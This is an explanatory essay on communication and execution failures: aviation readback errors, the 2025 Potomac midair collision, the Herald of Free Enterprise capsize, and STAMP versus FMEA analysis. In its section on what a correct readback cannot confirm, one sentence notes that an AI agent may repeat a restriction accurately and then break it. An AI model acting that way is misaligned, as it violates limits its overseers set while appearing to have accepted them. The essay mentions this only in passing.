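A pilot who repeats the instruction wrongly makes a readback error, and a controller who fails to correct it makes a hearback error. Because silence counts as agreement, the pilot cannot tell whether the controller checked the readback or was already thinking about the next aircraft.

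Hospitals use a similar routine called closed-loop communication. A nurse who takes a drug order by telephone writes it down and reads it back to the doctor. In a resuscitation, the team leader gives a task to a particular person, who repeats it and then reports when it is done. An ordinary readback does not include this last step, so it checks the wording of the order but not whether anyone carried it out.

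### Rules for what to repeat and when to say "take-off"

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, sets out the procedures in *Air Traffic Management* (2016), which it has amended several times since, including in November 2024. The *Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions* reproduces the readback requirements. Pilots must read back:

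- route clearances
- any permission to use a runway, whether to land, take off, go onto it, cross it or taxi along it against the direction of traffic, and any order to stop short of one
- the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, and instructions about altitude, heading or speed

Altimeter settings are on the list because a crew with the wrong one can follow every altitude instruction and still fly at the wrong height. The pilot may answer other instructions more briefly, as long as it is clear that the crew has understood and will comply. The pilot must include the call sign, and the controller should challenge a readback without one. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy.

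Today's rule about "take-off" is broader than the one Spain's investigators asked for after Tenerife. According to Nordian, a publisher of pilot training texts, the word is used only to clear an aircraft to take off or to cancel that clearance. At other times, pilots and controllers say "departure" or "airborne". SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* rules out even "after take-off", the phrase in the KLM route clearance, so under today's rules the captain would not have heard the word until he was cleared to take off.

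Another rule might have helped with the order that the radio whistle covered. Pilots now have to read back in full any instruction to hold, using "holding" or "hold short of". A controller who tells a crew to hold and hears neither phrase has reason to suspect that the message was lost.

*Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), explains that ICAO has also dropped the phrase "go ahead". The phrase invited a speaker to continue with a message or request, but could sound like permission to continue along the taxiway. Changes like these are easy to make and probably worthwhile, but they address only ambiguities that somebody has noticed.

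### How many errors get past the check?

Suppose pilots mishear 1 message in 100 and read every message back, and controllers catch 80 percent of the errors. Out of 1,000 messages, pilots mishear 10, controllers correct 8, and 2 get through:

0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.002

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the 80 percent applies equally to every kind of error. Many mishearings come from expectation. For example, a pilot who always lands on the right-hand runway might hear "right" when the controller says "left". If the controller also sends nearly everybody to that runway, the wrong readback will sound normal, so the expectation that caused the error also makes it hard to catch.

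Suppose 3 of the 10 mishearings are of this shared kind, and controllers catch only 20 percent of those but still catch 80 percent of the other 7.

| Kind of error | Misheard per 1,000 messages | Share caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Shared expectation | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 62% | 3.8 |

Nearly twice as many errors now get through, and most of them are shared errors, so listening better for ordinary ones would not help much. Even if controllers caught 95 percent of the ordinary errors, an error would still get through about 2.8 times in 1,000. The figures are invented, but the problem affects any check in which both people have the same habits.

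Readback is an even weaker check when the controller says the wrong thing. If a controller means "left" but says "right" from habit, an accurate readback will repeat the error. The controller then has to notice the mistake when the pilot repeats it, having missed it while speaking.

### What the radio recordings show

In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, had pilots and a former controller listen to tapes of ordinary radio traffic and transcribe every communication error. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered flights between airports, and *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered take-offs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) added the airspace around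 airports, where controllers direct arrivals and departures by radar. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) was a smaller count of en route traffic.

| Recordings | Hours | Instructions and other substantive messages | Read back in full | Readback errors | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 71% | 27 | 3 (11%) |
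| Tower, 1994 | 48 | 8,444 | 28% | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach, 1996 | 48 | 9,409 | 60% | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, 2017 | 10 | 1,169 | 74% | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Overall, pilots made about 6 readback errors per 1,000 messages. Controllers caught 68 percent of these errors and missed about 2 per 1,000 messages. The simple calculation gave the same number of missed errors, but with a higher error rate and with controllers catching 80 percent.

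The individual rates are uncertain because they are based on so few errors. Three misses out of 27 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 29 percent. The approach recordings are the best evidence, and they give a plausible range of about 29 to 51 percent. A controller in busy airspace probably misses at least a quarter of wrong readbacks.

The tapes also contain only the errors that pilots spoke aloud. In the tower recordings, pilots answered about a third of the messages with only "roger" or a click of the microphone, so nobody listening could have known if they had misheard. In the simple calculation, reading back only 65 percent of messages raises the number of errors that get through from 2 to 4.8 per 1,000. The higher figure is still optimistic, because more than half of the tower readbacks were partial.

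On the approach tapes, controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong heading readbacks but only 3 of 14 wrong altitude readbacks. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that this may be because a controller assigns the same altitudes again and again. Expectation can therefore help a controller notice a wrong number when the right one rarely changes, but it may also lead a controller who has just departed from the routine to accept a readback of the routine instruction. In one exchange on the tower tapes, the controller told a pilot to change to runway "one six left", and the pilot read back a clearance to land on "one six right".

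Long messages caused a disproportionate number of errors in the air, though not around the tower. In the 1993 recordings, only 4 percent of instructions had five or more pieces of information, but these led to 26 percent of the readback errors. Errors in shorter instructions could also be missed. In one case, the controller gave an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and the wrong altimeter setting. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which had come last, but missed the speed. In another case, a pilot cleared to 12,000 feet read back "two thousand", and the controller went on to the next item.

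Cardosi recommends at most four pieces of information in an unexpected en route message, and urges pilots to ask when they are unsure. Some pilots instead read back their best guess and rely on the controller to correct it. This saves them from having to ask, but if the guess is wrong, the controller has to notice the error without having been told that the pilot was unsure.

### Washington, 2025: an answer that sounded right

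On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. One controller was handling both aircraft on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the tower's recording with the helicopter's cockpit recorder for its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), and found that the helicopter crew had missed parts of two messages. In the table, "PAT two five" is the helicopter and the CRJ is the jet.

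| Seconds before the collision | The controller's message | Words that did not reach the crew | The crew's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | A CRJ south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet is "circling runway three three" | "circling" | Traffic in sight, request visual separation |
| 20 | Does the crew have the CRJ in sight? | None reported | None before the next message |
| 17 | "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J" | "two five pass behind that" | An aircraft in sight, request visual separation |

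Because of poor reception, the helicopter crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have been a strong hint about the jet's path. The jet had been approaching runway 1, but its crew had agreed to swing around and land on runway 33, which took it across the helicopter's route. The helicopter's instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, could still have worked out the path from the runway number, but the NTSB found that Army pilots in the unit were not very familiar with approaches to runway 33.

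The second gap occurred when one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the middle of the controller's instruction. According to slides that NTSB investigators (2026) presented at the board's meeting, the crew heard only "PAT…CRJ", and the controller did not know anything was missing.

Two seconds after the start of that instruction, the instructor pilot reported an aircraft in sight and requested visual separation, meaning that the crew would keep clear of it by eye. The reply fitted the controller's earlier question, so it sounded right. It showed that the crew had heard at least part of the exchange, but it did not identify the aircraft in sight or repeat the instruction to pass behind. A careful hearback could have caught the omission, but the controller was overloaded, with an automatic conflict alert sounding in the tower, and approved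 the request.

The instructor pilot's first answer was even less informative. Several airplanes were approaching from the south, and in the dark they looked like a tight cluster of lights. He replied almost immediately and did not point the jet out to the other pilot. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong airplane.

Controllers and crews were used to this exchange, and the answer had become so predictable that a controller learned very little from it. Visual separation was the normal way to keep traffic moving around the airport, and crews expected to ask for it. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic advisory before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. Two months before the accident, a team reviewing the tower had noted a few cases in which controllers told landing crews that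 a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter crew had said so.

It is uncertain whether the missing words would have prevented the collision. Six seconds before impact, the instructor pilot asked the other pilot to come left and guessed that their position over the river had prompted the controller's question. The NTSB takes this as a sign that he thought the CRJ was one of the airplanes heading for runway 1. Even if he had heard "pass behind", he might have applied it to the wrong airplane. A better command would have warned of the jet's position and directly ordered a turn, climb or descent, and the NTSB concluded that this could have averted the collision. The NTSB's statement of probable cause starts with the helicopter route, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed close to a runway approach, and does not mention the blocked radio message.

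Nearly half a century after Tenerife, the NTSB found that controllers still had no system to alert them when two people transmitted at once. The FAA issued a standard in 1994 for equipment that prevents simultaneous transmissions from blocking each other, but only one manufacturer gained approval under it. The agency announced plans to cancel the standard in 2012 and dropped those plans in July 2025, citing the accident. The NTSB has recommended technology that alerts controllers or crews to a possible blocked message.

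It also asked the FAA to study having helicopters and airplanes share a frequency when one controller handles both. The helicopter crew would then have heard the jet's crew accept the circling approach. But with more people on one frequency, they are more likely to talk over each other.

### What a correct readback cannot confirm

A pilot can read back an instruction correctly and still carry it out wrongly. One pilot on the approach tapes read back the right radio frequency and then dialed a different one. The mistake was discovered only because the pilot called back to ask for the frequency again. Software that compared instructions with readbacks might catch a swapped runway, because it would not be influenced by the controller's expectations, but it would have missed this error because the readback was correct. An AI agent may likewise repeat a restriction accurately and then break it.

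A correct readback can also come from the wrong aircraft. On the tower tapes, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway when the controller cleared one to land and the other, which was behind it, accepted the clearance. The intended flight landed safely. Call signs are supposed to prevent this mix-up, but in 81 cases on the tapes, pilots answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and about half of these mismatches went uncorrected.

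The hospital routine closes part of this gap because the receiver also reports when the task is done. A nurse can confirm that a drug has been given, which a readback cannot do, but staff still have to check the patient's pulse or blood pressure to know whether it worked. Similarly, an air traffic controller has to watch the radar or look out of the window to know that an aircraft has turned and that the turn has separated it from the others.

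All this talking takes up radio time. In the Kansas City recordings, somebody was speaking 35 percent of the time on average and 64 percent in the busiest hour. Lennertz and colleagues estimate that handing aircraft from one frequency to the next occupied the radio for about two of the ten hours, including the waits for a reply. Almost 2 percent of transmissions overlapped with another or were blocked. The frequency was busiest in bad weather, turbulence and heavy traffic, when pilots most need to ask for something. When it is nearly full, controllers tend to speak faster, which makes errors more likely, and pilots have less opportunity to read back, which makes those errors harder to catch.

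In the Washington exchange, the aircraft were 15 seconds apart when the instructor pilot gave his second answer, so the controller had almost no time to challenge it. The controller would have had to repeat the instruction and wait for another reply, and the crew would still have had to find the jet and turn.

Text messages to the cockpit avoid some of these problems. The Kansas City study was preparation for such a system, which sends an instruction to one aircraft and keeps it on the screen for the crew. Nobody can talk over it, and in some aircraft the crew can load it into their equipment by pressing a button. But a controller can still send the wrong instruction, a pilot can misread a correct one, and other crews can no longer overhear the exchange, as the Pan Am crew did at Tenerife.

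## Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987: safety orders that were not carried out

On the evening of March 6, 1987, the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open. About 23 minutes later, just outside the harbor, water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship rolled onto its side in calm weather. The doors worked, and closing them took less than three minutes. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and nobody on the bridge knew the doors were open.

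The British government appointed a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, to run a formal investigation with four assessors. He delivered the report on July 24, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1987). It found that at least 188 people had died, 150 of them passengers and 38 crew members. The official toll is now 193, and the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) describes the 188 as the deaths confirmed in the 1987 report. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* gave 543 passengers, but Sheen reported about 459 passengers and 80 crew, so the newspaper may have been counting everybody on board.

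### Where everyone was

Before departure, a loudspeaker call of "harbour stations" sent the crew to their posts. The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, accepted that it was his job to close the bow doors.

| Person | Part in closing the doors | Where he was as the ship left |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Stanley, assistant bosun | To close them | Asleep in his cabin |
| Terence Ayling, bosun | None, in his own view | At his harbour station |
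| Leslie Sabel, chief officer | As loading officer, to make sure they were secure | On the bridge |
| David Lewry, master | To make sure the ship was ready for sea | On the bridge |

Stanley had opened the doors when the ship arrived. He then supervised cleaning and maintenance until Ayling released him. He went to his cabin and slept through the call. Ayling was the last man on the vehicle deck and put the chain across after the final car. He could have closed the doors himself, but he told the inquiry that neither closing them nor making sure somebody else was there to do it had ever been part of his duties.

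The second officer had been in charge of loading until Sabel took over, about 15 minutes before departure. Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft (2011), in *Learning from the past for pro-activity*, describe this handover as unusual and mention tension between the two officers. Sabel said he saw a man he took to be Stanley walking toward the controls, and left for the bridge. Lewry saw him come in but did not ask whether the ship was secure, and Sabel did not report that it was. Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge, and no instrument there showed their position.

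### How water on the vehicle deck capsized the ship

The Herald was built for Calais, where vehicles could drive onto two decks at once. Zeebrugge had a single ramp, which could not reach the upper deck at the highest tides. The crew therefore filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The pumps were too slow to empty them before departure, so the ship left about 0.8 meters deeper at the bow than at the stern. Once the ship was past the harbor wall, Lewry increased speed, the bow wave rose, and water came in through the open doorway.

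Loose water is dangerous on a wide, open deck because it runs to whichever side is lower and pushes that side down further. Naval architects measure a ship's ability to recover from a small tilt by its metacentric height, which has to be positive for the ship to come back upright. A pool of length l and width b reduces it by

l × b³ / (12 × V)

where V is the volume of water the hull displaces. Take an invented ferry that displaces 9,000 cubic meters and has a metacentric height of 2 meters. A pool 30 meters long and 20 meters wide takes away about 2.2 meters, so the ferry can no longer stay upright. Depth does not appear in the formula, although a very thin film would run to one side and soon stop making things worse. A wall down the middle of the pool would cut the loss to a quarter, but walls get in the way on a deck designed for driving straight through.

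Sheen concluded that the Herald lurched rapidly to port, perhaps by 30 degrees. Water collected on the low side and briefly steadied the ship. More water kept coming through the doorway, and the ship rolled more slowly until it lay on its side. Only the shallow water kept it from sinking completely.

### Two orders for one officer

A company instruction from July 1984 required the officer loading the main vehicle deck to ensure that the bow and stern doors were secure when the ship left port. Officers had come to read this as a duty to see that somebody was at the controls, ready to close the doors. On March 6, the loading officer did not fully carry out even this weaker check.

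The officers had a reason for doing less than the order required. Another company order called for the officer of the watch or the master to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing time. If the officer of the watch was also the loading officer, he could not follow both orders. The senior master of another company ferry had told management in 1982 that the bridge order was impractical, because both of a ship's available officers were busy loading until departure. The Zeebrugge route made the conflict worse. Ships on the Calais route carried a master and three deck officers. The Herald carried a master and two, on the grounds that the longer crossing gave them more time to rest, but the longer crossing gave them no extra help in port.

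Sheen asked why the loading officer could not stay for the three minutes it took to close the doors. The answer was that officers always felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading was finished. In August 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had told staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow, and added, "sailing late out of Zeebrugge isn't on. It's 15 minutes early for us." On the night of the accident, the ship was already late. In "Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering", a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson traces this pressure to competition between ferry companies, which also led the owner, Townsend Thoresen, to want ships that could load and accelerate quickly.

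The two demands on the loading officer also differed in their feedback. Managers could look up the departure time of every sailing, but nobody recorded when the doors had closed. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, by the psychologist James Reason (1990), describes this imbalance as general. Feedback about production is quick, clear and often pleasant, whereas feedback about safety is intermittent, mostly negative and perhaps compelling only after a disaster. If an officer had stayed below to watch the doors, people would have seen the late departure but not the benefit.

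### When silence means that all is well

The ship's standing orders did not mention the bow doors. They required heads of departments to report any deficiency that would keep the ship from being ready to sail on time. If no report came, the master would assume the ship was "ready for sea in all respects". Sheen thought the order was probably meant to cover defects in equipment, but masters had come to take the absence of a report as evidence that everything had been done.

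The rule of reporting only problems relies on somebody knowing about them. If the doors jam, the man at the controls can telephone the bridge, but nobody will call if he is not there. The table compares this rule with one that requires a report once the doors are shut.

| On the vehicle deck | What the master hears if crews report only problems | What the master hears if crews must report "closed" |
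|---|---|---|
| The doors close | Nothing, so the ship sails | "Closed", so the ship sails |
| The doors jam and the crew reports it | "Jammed", so the ship waits | "Jammed", so the ship waits |
| The doors jam and the telephone is dead | Nothing, so the ship sails | Nothing, so the ship waits |
| Nobody comes to close the doors | Nothing, so the ship sails | Nothing, so the ship waits |

Sabel may even have complied with the standing order. He expected Stanley to close the doors, so he knew of no deficiency to report. The missing step was for the person given the task to say that it was done, a step that hospital resuscitation teams add to their readback.

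Requiring a report means that a ship with its doors shut will wait at the berth whenever the message does not arrive. Reporting can also become a habit, and a crewman who says "closed" on every departure may start saying it before he has looked, much as the helicopter pilots near Washington sometimes reported traffic in sight before they had seen it. An indicator light driven by a sensor on the door avoids this habit.

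Unlike the crews at Tenerife, the people on the Herald's bridge had plenty of time, because the ship took about 19 minutes to reach the harbor wall. If any of them had learned during that time that the doors were open, they could have sent a man to close them, or at least kept the ship slow, with a quarter of an hour to spare.

### What management already knew

Company ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. In October 1983, the assistant bosun of the Herald's sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had left both sets of doors open at Dover, apparently because he had fallen asleep. Management knew about some of these sailings but did not tell the other masters. Lewry told the inquiry that if he had heard of any of them, he would have demanded a report that the doors were closed.

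In June 1985 Captain Blowers, master of the Pride, pointed out that nothing on the bridge showed whether the ship's most important watertight doors were closed, and he proposed adding indicator lights to an existing panel. The proposal went to several managers for comment. One asked if the bridge needed an indicator to show "whether the deck storekeeper is awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" A third assumed that whoever shut the doors would tell the bridge if there was a problem. When masters raised the matter again in 1986, a manager saw no need for a light because the seaman closing the doors would be standing at the panel and watching them.

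In all of these replies, the managers assumed that the seaman was at his post, which is what the light would have checked. In STAMP's terms, their process model treated the seaman as an actuator that always worked, although one seaman had fallen asleep two years earlier. Sheen thought that if management had taken the 1985 request seriously, the lights could have been in place by early 1986 and might well have prevented the disaster. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted them to its other ships.

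Masters had also asked for a faster ballast pump, which would have helped the Herald leave on an even keel, but the company considered the estimated cost of £25,000 prohibitive. In January 1987 the ship's senior master, Captain Kirby, complained that 36 deck officers had served on the Herald in five months and asked for a permanent team. An unwritten routine, such as one officer knowing that another always waits for the doors, is hard to maintain when so many officers are new.

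Sheen found Stanley, Sabel and Lewry seriously negligent, and called Sabel's failure the most immediate. But he placed the "underlying or cardinal faults" higher up in the company, which he described as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The directors had never asked themselves what orders were needed to keep their ships safe, and one of them testified that no director was solely responsible for safety.

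### Negligence, latent failures or a missing loop

Stanley, Sabel and Lewry could each have saved the ship by doing his job, and the inquiry suspended the two officers' certificates. Stanley admitted his failure, and KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* reports that it haunted him until he died at 58. But blaming individuals is a poor guide to prevention. The same lapse had happened in 1983 with another man on another ship, so replacing Stanley would not have removed the danger.

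Reason distinguishes active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line workers, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose harm stays hidden until a local event triggers it. He compares latent failures to pathogens already in the body. On this account, the Herald's crew inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals and bad management, and the bow-down trim at high tide was one of the local triggers. The account is consistent with the earlier sailings with open doors that did not end in a capsize.

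As evidence that most causes lie away from the front line, Reason cites 387 root causes of events at nuclear power plants, of which operators initiated only about 8 percent. That figure matches a single category in the data, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 percent of the human performance causes, which were in turn 52 percent of the total. The figure would be higher if poor training or miscommunication were counted as partly the operators' own failures. Reason also attributes the open doors to a "bizarre combination of active failures", which is hard to reconcile with at least five precedents.

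Leveson objects to Reason's idea that several defenses are very unlikely to fail together. On the Herald, the first officer (Sabel) was supposed to check the assistant bosun's work, but this redundant check did not help. The two failures were not independent, so one could not simply multiply their small probabilities to get a tiny one. The officer left early because of the schedule and because he trusted the man he was meant to check. The objection applies more to Reason's arithmetic than to his account of management, which also traces many failures to the same decisions by senior managers.

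In a STAMP analysis, the safety constraint is that the ship must not go to sea with its doors open. The call to harbour stations was correct and timely, but Stanley did not act on it, which is inadequate execution. Lewry's decision to sail was then an unsafe control action, because in his process model the doors were closed and he received no report to correct it. At the company level, management had issued an order about the doors without giving the loading officer time to obey it, and had no way of learning that officers across the fleet had reinterpreted it. Another reminder to close the doors would have failed for the same reasons. For the order to work, someone had to be free to carry it out, and there had to be a signal that it had been done.

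This reading identifies what to repair more specifically than "latent failures" does, but it benefits from hindsight. Praetorius and colleagues reanalyzed the accident with another systems method, which maps how normal variations in 34 shipboard tasks can combine. They found no new causes, mainly because their only evidence was Sheen's report. A STAMP analysis of the same report has the same limit. Sheen had already identified the missing lights, the conflicting orders and the reliance on silence without such a model.

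### New rules for doors and companies

After the disaster, British regulations required crews to close the doors at the berth and report doing so, and required door indicators on the bridge, according to BTW Media. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, added requirements for fail-safe door indicators, leakage monitoring and greater stability. A fail-safe indicator shows the door as not closed if a wire breaks, so a fault in the feedback delays departure.

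Other changes were aimed at the owners. In 1993 the International Maritime Organization adopted the International Safety Management Code, which requires companies to set up a safety management system that outsiders can audit. *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, published by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, calls the accident a major reason for the code. Britain created the Marine Accident Investigation Branch in 1989. In 1990 a judge halted the ferry company's manslaughter trial because prosecutors could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. Parliament did not remove that obstacle until 2007.

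Praetorius and colleagues consider the code too open to interpretation to help much in preventing accidents. Enforcement also has a feedback problem. In 1988 the government told Parliament that its surveyors would continue to survey every British passenger ship once a year and inspect ships at random in between (Hansard, 1988). A surveyor can confirm that the door lights work, but a ferry leaves port hundreds of times between surveys, and each time it is up to the master to wait for the lights.

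## How STAMP defined the failure to execute a command, 2004 to 2011

In STAMP, the stuck valve at Three Mile Island and the sleeping crewman on the Herald of Free Enterprise belong to the same category, inadequate execution of the control action. Leveson's 2004 paper covers this category in only two sentences. One defines it as a failure to transmit a command or carry it out, and the other gives an example from engineering projects. In her 2011 book, Leveson expanded the definition and moved several causes to other categories.

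### Three groups of flaws in 2004

Leveson sorted the flaws in a control loop into three groups. The control algorithm in the table is the rule or procedure a controller uses to choose its commands.

| Group | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Inadequate control actions | Nobody identified the hazard; the control algorithm does not enforce the constraint; the process model is wrong; several controllers fail to coordinate |
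| Inadequate execution | Communication flaw; inadequate actuator operation; time lag |
| Inadequate or missing feedback | No feedback in the design; communication flaw; time lag; inadequate sensor operation |

A communication flaw can occur without any equipment failing. Leveson describes one behind the 1994 accident in which American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots used a jam-resistant radio mode and had orders to switch out of it for types of aircraft that could not receive it. The list of those types left out the Black Hawks, so the helicopter crews could not hear the fighters' calls.

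Inadequate actuator operation covers both equipment and people, such as a valve that jams or a crewman who stays in bed instead of doing his task. Time lag is harder to separate from the other two entries, because a slow signal is also a communication flaw and a slow valve is also an inadequate actuator. "Time lag" therefore describes a symptom, and the investigator still has to find out where the delay occurred.

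Broken parts are still causes of accidents in STAMP, but Leveson also wants to know why they broke. Perhaps the manufacturer had poor controls, the part was too weak for the job, or nobody maintained it. An investigator also has to explain why the design let one broken part do so much harm.

### A climb the aircraft cannot make

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied the classification to TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The pilot is the actuator for this advice, and the aircraft's control systems are the actuators for the pilot. Those control systems can fail, but Leveson also points to a subtler problem: the advice may exceed what the aircraft can do.

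Suppose TCAS calls for a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, but a heavily loaded aircraft at high altitude can manage only 500. The message reaches the pilot, the pilot obeys at once, and the engines deliver full power, but the aircraft still doesn't gain enough height. Leveson concludes that TCAS needs data on the performance limits of both its own aircraft and the other one. This failure in execution is therefore fixed by changing the controller's process model.

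### What changed in 2011

In the book, Leveson starts from the premise that in any accident, either the controller did not enforce the safety constraints or "Appropriate control actions were provided but not followed." This wording covers cases where nothing failed. However, the word "followed" suits a crew or an agency better than a valve, and it can suggest disobedience when the cause was a loose wire.

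Leveson gives four reasons why a process might not carry out a correct command:

- a flaw in the control path
- a fault in the actuator or in part of the controlled process
- a missing input that the action depends on, such as power
- an outside disturbance that the controller does not handle

Missing inputs were not on the 2004 list. Leveson returns to the English chemical reactor to show a similar problem. Engineers could require the software to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but too little water might come through the open valve. The reactor would then overheat even though the software had followed the rule. Leveson therefore wants the software to check that water is flowing before it lets the catalyst in. A missing input can also disable several actuators at once, as when a power cut stops both a water pump and a backup pump that shares its power supply.

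Disturbances fit less well in the category of commands that were not carried out. When the sun overheats the room, the valve has still carried out the thermostat's command. If the thermostat could also have lowered the blinds, the fault was that it did not issue that command. If it could not, the designers gave it too little control over the room. In 2004 Leveson had put the handling of disturbances under control actions, which seems the better place for it.

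Other causes moved too.

| Cause | Where it was in 2004 | Where it was in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong feedback | A group of its own | Mainly under the controller's process model |
| Poor coordination between controllers | Under inadequate control actions | A group of its own |
| Delay | In all three groups | Mainly under the control algorithm |

Leveson distinguishes similarly between decision and execution within a single person. An operator who means to press button A but presses B has made a slip, while one who presses A as intended, when A was the wrong button, has made a mistake. Moving the buttons further apart will reduce slips but not mistakes.

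The 2011 version of STPA separates decision from execution less clearly. It starts with four ways a control action can be hazardous, one of which is that a necessary action "is not provided or is not followed". In Leveson's example, a high-energy power source is behind a door, and a controller should cut the power when somebody opens the door. The entry "Power not turned off when door opened" in the table of hazards could mean that the controller never gave the command or that the command had no effect.

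The next step of the analysis separates these cases. The actuator may never receive the command, may not act on it, may act late, or may carry out "on" and "off" in the wrong order. But Leveson says the first step may be enough for some systems. An analyst who stopped there would have a rule for the controller but would not have checked the switch. The 2018 handbook includes a separate search for failed execution.

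### Whose fault is a delay?

Leveson moved most of the discussion of delay to the control algorithm, which made ordinary delay the controller's responsibility. For example, if pilots normally take five seconds to respond to a TCAS warning, a warning that leaves them only four comes too late, however well they carry it out.

The diagram of flaws in the book still has "Delayed operation" next to the actuator. The two placements are compatible if the control algorithm has to account for delays a designer should expect, and the actuator entry covers only unexpected ones. A pilot's 20-second delay in responding would then count as a failure of execution. The classification of a delay can change as people learn about it. The first time an aging valve opens too slowly, the fault is in the valve. If maintenance records show it slowing year after year and nobody changes the timing of the command,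 the fault is in the control algorithm.

### Safety information that never reaches the designers

The 2004 definition gives only one example of failed execution, and it is about the people who build a system. Safety engineers identify the hazards and the constraints needed to control them, but do not communicate this information adequately to the designers and testers. Leveson kept the example in 2011 and added that the designers and testers may receive the information but not use it properly.

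Here the safety engineers are the controller, and the design work is the controlled process. Suppose the engineers decide that catalyst must never flow without cooling water, and record this in a hazard report. The programmers work from a different document, which omits the requirement. The testers check the software against that same document, so they find nothing wrong, and years later the reactor overheats.

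An investigator who studies the plant will find that the software made a bad decision, but studying the project will show that a correct instruction was lost before it reached the programmers. Rewriting the software would protect this reactor, but the company's next one would be at risk until someone fixed how instructions get from the safety engineers to the programmers.

The example stretches the idea of a command. If safety engineers can only advise, designers who ignore them have not failed to execute a command. The weakness is then higher up, with the managers who gave the safety engineers no authority.

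### Broken valves and misjudged ones

Engineers had long looked for hazards by asking what could break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then trace the effects up to the whole system. FMEA can account for a stuck valve as well as STAMP can.

An analysis of failures can still miss design errors. Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system after an operator commanded a relief valve to open and it stayed shut. Two lights on the control board indicated that the valve had opened, so the operator did not open the backup valve. The lights responded to the signal at the valve, not to its position, the same flaw as at Three Mile Island. An extensive quantitative analysis had assumed that the two valves were unlikely to fail together. It had ignored the possibility of a design error in the wiring, which could leave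 the backup valve unopened even if it worked.

FMEA works less well when the actuator works but the controller is wrong about it, as when TCAS orders a climb that the aircraft cannot make. Leveson gives another example from a missile defense system, in which a fire control computer sends a launch station the command that enables it to fire. During tests, the station is connected to missile simulators instead of live interceptors. The station reports which of the two it is connected to, but in the short time before the report arrives, the computer could send a command meant for a test to a station with live missiles. The command would arrive intact and the station would obey it. A list of failed parts would omit this problem because no part has failed. STAMP classifies it as an error in the computer's process model of the launch station.

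### The reliability engineer's reply

A reliability engineer could object that FMEA covers more than broken parts. *MIL-STD-1629A*, the 1980 US military standard for the method, lets analysts work from functions instead of hardware and requires them to identify "item and interface failure modes". For each one, they must consider conditions such as premature operation, failure to start or stop at the prescribed time, and lost or degraded output. These conditions are close to STPA's list of hazardous control actions.

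The German automotive industry association (VDA, 2025) included incomplete requirements and incomplete interface definitions among the weak points that an FMEA of software should find. An engineer could therefore enter "advice exceeds climb performance" as a failure of the interface between TCAS and the aircraft. In HAZOP, an older method, a team works through a list of prompts. Leveson also notes that one of these is "no flow", which would lead the team to find the reactor's missing water.

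Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) offer some support for the objection in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. The results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Their FMEA covered much more than broken parts, including interface errors, signals between hardware and software, and timing. They also took "provided" in STPA to mean correctly delivered, which puts a lost command in the same class as one that the controller never gave. However, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, another established method.

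An FMEA can include a misjudged actuator, as the objection says, but noticing one is harder. Under *MIL-STD-1629A*, contractors define failure by the allowable limits for each specified output. An aircraft that climbs as fast as its manufacturer promised and a TCAS unit that calculates its advice as specified are both within their limits. The problem is in their combination, which analysts list on the worksheet only if somebody has already thought of it. VDA acknowledges that FMEA excludes risks from states that nobody has specified or modeled.

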